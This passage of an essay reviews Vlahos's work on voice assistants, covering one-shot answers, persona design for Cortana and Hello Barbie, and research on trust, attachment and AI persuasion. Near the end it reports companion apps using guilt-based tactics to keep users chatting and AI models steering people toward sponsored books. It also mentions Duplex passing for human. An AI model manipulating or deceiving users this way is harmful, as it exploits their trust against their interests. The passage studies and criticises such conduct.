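Pew's figures also support a common reply to Vlahos, that few people read past the top links anyway. Even without a summary, 85% of visits did not lead to a click on a result. Readers who open several sources and compare them were already unusual in 2025. But a reader who never clicks still sees the titles and names of several sites and can change their mind, while someone listening to a smart speaker sees none of them.

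Melumad and Yun (2025) compared what people learn from AI summaries and from web links in seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People used one or the other to research a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice about it. Those who used the summaries wrote shorter and less original advice, even when the facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to people learning more deeply when they have to find and combine the information themselves. This supports Vlahos, although the experiments used text and measured the quality of advice more than lasting knowledge.

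Follow-up questions can recover some of what is lost. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better response. Alexa+ users can do this aloud, which was hardly possible with the Alexa of 2019. But asking again only helps people who suspect the first answer is wrong.

### Publishers and restaurants outside position zero

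Websites depend on visitors for advertising revenue, and a direct answer can remove the reason to visit. Vlahos's example is Celebrity Net Worth, a site that estimates how rich famous people are. Its founder, Brian Warner, said that traffic fell by 80% after Google began showing the site's figures in its own results. A site can lose visitors for other reasons, but his explanation is plausible because someone who looks up a celebrity's net worth usually needs only the number.

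Google argued that snippets bring publishers traffic, and pointed out that publishers share tips on how to win them. A snippet that explains part of a recipe may attract readers to the rest, but one that gives an actor's fortune leaves them nothing more to read. Competition for position zero shows that each site would rather be there than below it, but not that publishers as a group gain.

Pew's data suggest that websites lose visits when a search shows an AI summary. People visited a listed site on about 9% of searches with a summary, including clicks on the summary's sources, and on 15% of searches without one, so visits were 40% less frequent with a summary. The loss should be larger with voice, since the listener has nothing to click, but no public study measures the loss from spoken answers.

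Local businesses face a similar problem. Vlahos imagines a sushi restaurant with several rivals nearby. On a phone, a restaurant ranked fifth can still attract a customer with a good photograph or a lower price. If a smart speaker recommends only one restaurant, ranking fifth is little better than ranking fiftieth. The customer can ask for another suggestion, but the assistant chooses that one too.

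### Two forecasts

The essay cited analysts' estimates that up to half of all searches would be spoken by 2020, but the actual share was almost certainly below half. Google put voice searches at more than 20% of mobile searches in 2016, according to *Alexa! Give Us Back Our Freedom!* (Wadhwa and Salkever, 2017). Smart speakers added little. Alexa received 130 million questions a day in 2018, roughly 2% of Google's daily searches in 2016, when Google handled at least 2 trillion a year, or about 5.5 billion a day. One-shot answers still became common, but mostly as text on screens, which is why so much of the evidence about them comes from screens.

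Vlahos also forecast that companies would eventually pay for a place in spoken answers, which has come true only in part. Paid placement has reached AI answers in text. Google began putting advertisements in AI Overviews in 2024, and OpenAI started testing them in ChatGPT in early 2026. Paid placement has been slower to reach spoken answers. In 2022 Amazon announced a feature that lets brands supply answers to questions shoppers ask Alexa, and in 2025 Andy Jassy told investors that advertising could have a role in Alexa+, but neither amounts to selling the single answer to the highest bidder.

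A paid answer would be harder to recognise in speech than on a screen. The word "Sponsored" can stay beside an advertisement on a screen, but an assistant would say it only once. One study in the 2022 review found that spoken warnings accompanying misinformation were ineffective, and spoken advertising labels might be ineffective too.

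## How a humanlike voice wins trust and influence

How people feel about an assistant may also affect whether they question what it tells them. People tend to attribute human thoughts and feelings to a machine that talks, a habit psychologists call anthropomorphism. The worry is that if designers also give the machine an appealing persona, a character with its own tastes and humour, people will like it and therefore trust it more and use it for longer. They would then tell it more about themselves, and the company behind it could influence them more easily.

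Vlahos documents the first half of this argument fairly well, mostly through interviews with designers, but says much less about the second half. The publisher's description in O'Reilly's *Talk to Me* (2019) raises the question of whether people will become emotionally dependent on lifelike computers and confide in them too much. In a passage from the book quoted by strategy+business, Vlahos writes that voice offers new ways to advertise and "monetize people's attention", but he does not say there that companies would exploit friendship to do so. Judith Shulevitz, who wrote about the same products for The Atlantic, makes that argument. On the history programme BackStory's *Alexa, I'm lonely*, she asked whether it would be dangerous to grow attached to a device whose real purpose is to sell things.

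### Why people treat machines as people

Vlahos gives evidence that people anthropomorphize even machines that cannot talk. *How Scientists Are Bringing Our AI Assistants to Life* (Vlahos, 2019), an extract from his book in Discover magazine, describes a study of people who owned Roombas, disc-shaped robots that vacuum floors. Ja-Young Sung, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, found that nearly two-thirds of the owners attributed intentions, feelings or personality traits to the machine. When Sung asked for details of the people in each household, three owners included their Roomba, with its name and age.

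Children responded similarly to robots that could not converse. *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child* (Vlahos, 2015) describes how researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) introduced children in 2001 to two robots, Cog and Kismet, that made eye contact and gestured. Most of the children said afterwards that the robots could listen, feel and care about them, even though the researchers had shown them how the robots worked and let them take the controls. Telling a child that an assistant is only software may therefore do little to stop the child from believing that it feels and cares.

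A voice may strengthen anthropomorphism, although it isn't necessary for it. Shulevitz (2018), in *Alexa, Should We Trust You?*, argues that people react strongly to voices because, for almost all of human history, hearing one meant that somebody was nearby. A voice also carries tone, rhythm and pitch, from which listeners guess at a speaker's mood. She cites a 2017 study that found people were better at recognising each other's feelings when they talked without seeing each other. But that study was about human speakers, and a synthetic voice may not have the same effect. Her other evidence is that she told her Google Assistant more than once that she was lonely, something she would not usually tell her husband.

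### How Microsoft wrote Cortana

In 2014 Jonathan Foster, a former screenwriter, put together a team at Microsoft to write a personality for its voice assistant, Cortana. Marcus Ash, a product manager, asked the team who Cortana would be if it were a person. Microsoft's researchers had interviewed human executive assistants and learned that they try to be cheerful without letting anyone treat them as servants, so the team aimed for warmth with some professional distance. Microsoft borrowed the name and the voice actress from a character in its Halo video games, but dropped her skimpy costume. The writers gave the assistant a fondness for *Star Trek*, a little Klingon and the habit of celebrating Pi Day. Foster wanted this much detail because, he said, research showed that everyone dislikes a vague personality.

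Microsoft gave Cortana a persona mainly for commercial reasons. Cortana could do more for customers who gave it access to their calendars, emails, locations or details such as frequent-flyer numbers. Microsoft's research indicated that people who liked Cortana's personality would be less likely to think it would abuse sensitive information. Ash also expected a likeable character to keep people talking, which would give Microsoft more data to improve the system.

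Ash's account is the strongest evidence in Vlahos's work that companies use personality to win trust, because he was a manager who helped to do it. It is also a little disturbing, since customers could learn nothing from Cortana's taste in films about how Microsoft handled their data, and those who worried less were no safer. But Ash was describing what Microsoft expected, and Vlahos gives no figures for how many more people shared their calendars as a result. Microsoft later withdrew Cortana from Windows, which suggests that a detailed character was not enough to keep the product going.

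Other companies told Vlahos that customers liked personas. Adam Cheyer, one of Siri's creators, had seen no point in giving it jokes, but he conceded after the launch that its humanlike manner delighted users more than any other feature. Google found that the Assistant apps with the best user retention had strong personas. Amazon reported that more than half of people's interactions with Alexa were "nonutilitarian and entertainment-related". These findings are weaker than they sound. The apps with strong personas may also have been better built, since a developer that can afford good writers can probably afford good engineers too, and Amazon's category is broad enough that it may include uses unrelated to Alexa's persona.

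Later research supports the link between a friendly manner and trust. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, analysed more than 2,000 exchanges between people and chatbots. A chatbot's warmth and its apparent understanding of the user predicted how humanlike people found it, how much they trusted it and how close they felt to it. Competence also predicted trust, though not how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so a company can also win trust by making its product useful.

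The designers set themselves limits. Foster said his team did not want Cortana to pass for human, and Emma Coats, whom Google hired from Pixar to work on its assistant's personality, had a similar rule. Google appeared to break that rule in 2018 when it demonstrated Duplex, software that phones businesses for customers. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and neither receptionist in the demonstration realised she was talking to a machine. After criticism, Google said Duplex would always identify itself.

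Writers had to compose each persona by hand, so all of a company's customers got much the same one. Vlahos predicted to The Verge that assistants would come to differ from one user to the next. He found an extreme version of this idea in a patent assigned to Google, *Methods and Systems for Robot Personality Development*. The robot it describes would go through its user's emails, text messages, photos and television viewing, infer the user's mood and wishes, and adopt the personality that suited them best. Vlahos thought this was far from reality, and companies patent many things they never make.

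Large language models have removed one of the obstacles, because a few paragraphs of instructions can now give a chatbot a new character. It is less clear whether personalizing a chatbot makes people more attached to it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied thousands of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and found that emotional conversations were about as common among users who had given ChatGPT their own instructions as among those who had not.

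### A doll as the perfect friend

Hello Barbie, the talking doll that Vlahos wrote about in 2015, brought persona design to children as young as three. Mattel made it with ToyTalk, a San Francisco company. The doll recorded only while a child held down its belt buckle, and sent the sound to ToyTalk's servers. Software there turned the speech into text, looked for keywords, and chose one of 8,000 lines that writers had scripted and an actress had recorded. When the doll asked how a child was, it answered "good" or "fine" with "Great! Me, too," and "bad" with sympathy. The writers also supplied all-purpose lines, such as "Really? No way!", for answers they had not foreseen.

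The writers also flagged important questions so the system would store a child's answers and use them days or weeks later. Sarah Wulfeck, one of ToyTalk's writers, said the doll should always know a child's favourite colour, and should know if the child's grandmother had died so it would not mention her. Her team was trying to build the doll's personality "into the perfect friend". Wulfeck had no doubt that girls would ask it intimate questions they would not ask an adult.

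ToyTalk expected children to confide in the doll and prepared for this with some care. If a child mentioned bullying, the doll would tell her to talk to a grown-up. But the scripts could not cover everything. In one test, a seven-year-old named Tiara said tensely that her sister had helped with her project and then destroyed it. The doll replied "Oh, yeah, tell me more!" and then suggested that she tell her sister how cool she was. The girls who tested the doll still said it was a good listener.

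The same article, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Now I have a brain*, reports an experiment by Peter Kahn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, and his colleagues. They had 90 children and teenagers play I Spy with a robot named Robovie. An adult interrupted the game and told the robot to go into a closet. Following a script, the robot objected that this was unfair and said it was scared. Nearly 90% of the participants agreed with its protests, and more than half thought it was "not all right" to put it in the closet. Vlahos mentions no comparison with a silent robot, so it is hard to tell how much the speech contributed.

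Vlahos told The Verge that children and the elderly are "really the guinea pigs" for this technology. Older people are often alone, he said, and those with dementia may find it harder to recognise that an assistant is not alive. Young children have a weaker grasp of what is real. Noel Sharkey, a University of Sheffield professor who studies robot ethics, asked Vlahos, if a child can talk to a doll all the time, "why bother making friends?"

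Vlahos shares the fear that people will seek less human company, but he is ambivalent, having made a chatbot of his own father. He argued that people already spend much of their time with computers, so it is good if speech makes that time feel more natural. Both views could be right, because a computer that is more pleasant to talk to is a better tool and also a more tempting substitute for company.

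### Do voices make people more attached?

The best evidence comes from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and randomly assigned each participant to typed conversation, a professional-sounding voice, or a warmer, more expressive voice. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, so the results may not hold for people who drop out.

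Participants with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for the professional voice and 4.35 minutes for text. This fits the idea that voice and personality keep people talking, though part of the difference may be because listening takes longer than reading.

The other results fit the theory less well. For the same amount of daily use, people in both voice groups ended the month less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The differences were small, and the larger of the two for dependence was about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. They also faded among people who used the chatbot for longer, and heavy users of the professional voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Comparing people at equal use would also miss any harm caused by a voice making people talk for longer.

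People who typed also disclosed more about themselves than people who spoke. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because typing is more private, especially in public places. Privacy should also matter with a smart speaker in a kitchen, where the rest of the family can hear. Hello Barbie's writers expected a girl alone in her bedroom to confide in the doll, but an Echo's owner may have more reason to hold back.

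In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the typed conversations contained the most emotion overall. But when Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over nearly 400,000 conversations that ordinary users had with ChatGPT in late 2024, most signs of emotion were between three and ten times as common in voice conversations as in typed ones. People who already want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice, and the voice itself probably causes much less of the difference than the raw figures suggest.

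Even the trial did not isolate the effect of the voice, because the instructions that made ChatGPT sound warmer or more professional also changed what it said. The researchers also randomly gave each voice user a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. Because the voices were assigned at random, their sound may well have been the cause. But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and Fang and colleagues say it needs its own controlled test.

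Across the whole trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. These are correlations, since participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes, and lonely people may simply have talked for longer. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain the drop. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include such a group, assigning some people to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and others to play games. It reports no significant overall effect on their social lives after three weeks.

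However, a conversation can change what people want later. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to choose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had initially wanted it. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, apparently the same trial of 981 people, preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans only when the conversations turned personal.

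Before the chats, Shi and colleagues also asked people what they expected. On average, people thought a human would be more supportive than an AI, but also more judgmental and less likely to keep a confidence. The human was a stranger, so these answers are weak evidence of how people would compare an AI with a close friend. The belief that an AI is more likely to keep a confidence is doubtful, because companies store conversations and pay people to review some of them.

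De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics to keep them talking, such as making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye. The apps used text rather than voice, and companion apps make money from attention more directly than Alexa does, but these tactics are much closer to manipulation than anything Vlahos describes.

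### Persuasion without friendship

The last step in the argument is that a trusted assistant can change what people think or buy. AI is persuasive in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that chatting with an AI model about a political issue was 41% to 52% more persuasive, depending on the model, than reading a message the AI had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of chatting with one model remained.

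AI models can also be more persuasive than skilled humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about another topic did. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

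The AI models' advantage seems to have come from information rather than friendship, so an assistant can evidently change minds without a charming persona. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

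These results may overstate what a spoken assistant could do. A reply of 294 words would take about two minutes to say, and few people would listen to an Echo for that long. But the slowed-down AI produced only about 33 words a minute, and a spoken assistant could deliver facts much faster. A voice might also add persuasive force. To test this, researchers would have to give the same words to one group in speech and to another in text, then measure how far each group changed its mind.

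In all these political experiments, the AI argued its case openly. People usually fear something subtler from household assistants, such as a slight slant that lasts for months. Single conversations cannot show how well that would work. In the first study by Hackenburg and colleagues, they typically lasted about 14 minutes. People would not argue back against a slant they did not notice, but a slant that faint would probably also have to leave out most of the facts that made the open persuasion effective.

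Shopping may be a different matter, because people often have no firm opinion to defend. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 participants each chose a book in one of five versions of an experiment. If they had picked at random, 20% would have chosen a sponsored book. The actual share ranged from 22% in the least effective version to 61% in the most effective. Customers don't have to love Alexa for Amazon to get results like that, as long as they accept its suggestions about things they don't much care about, such as which batteries to buy.
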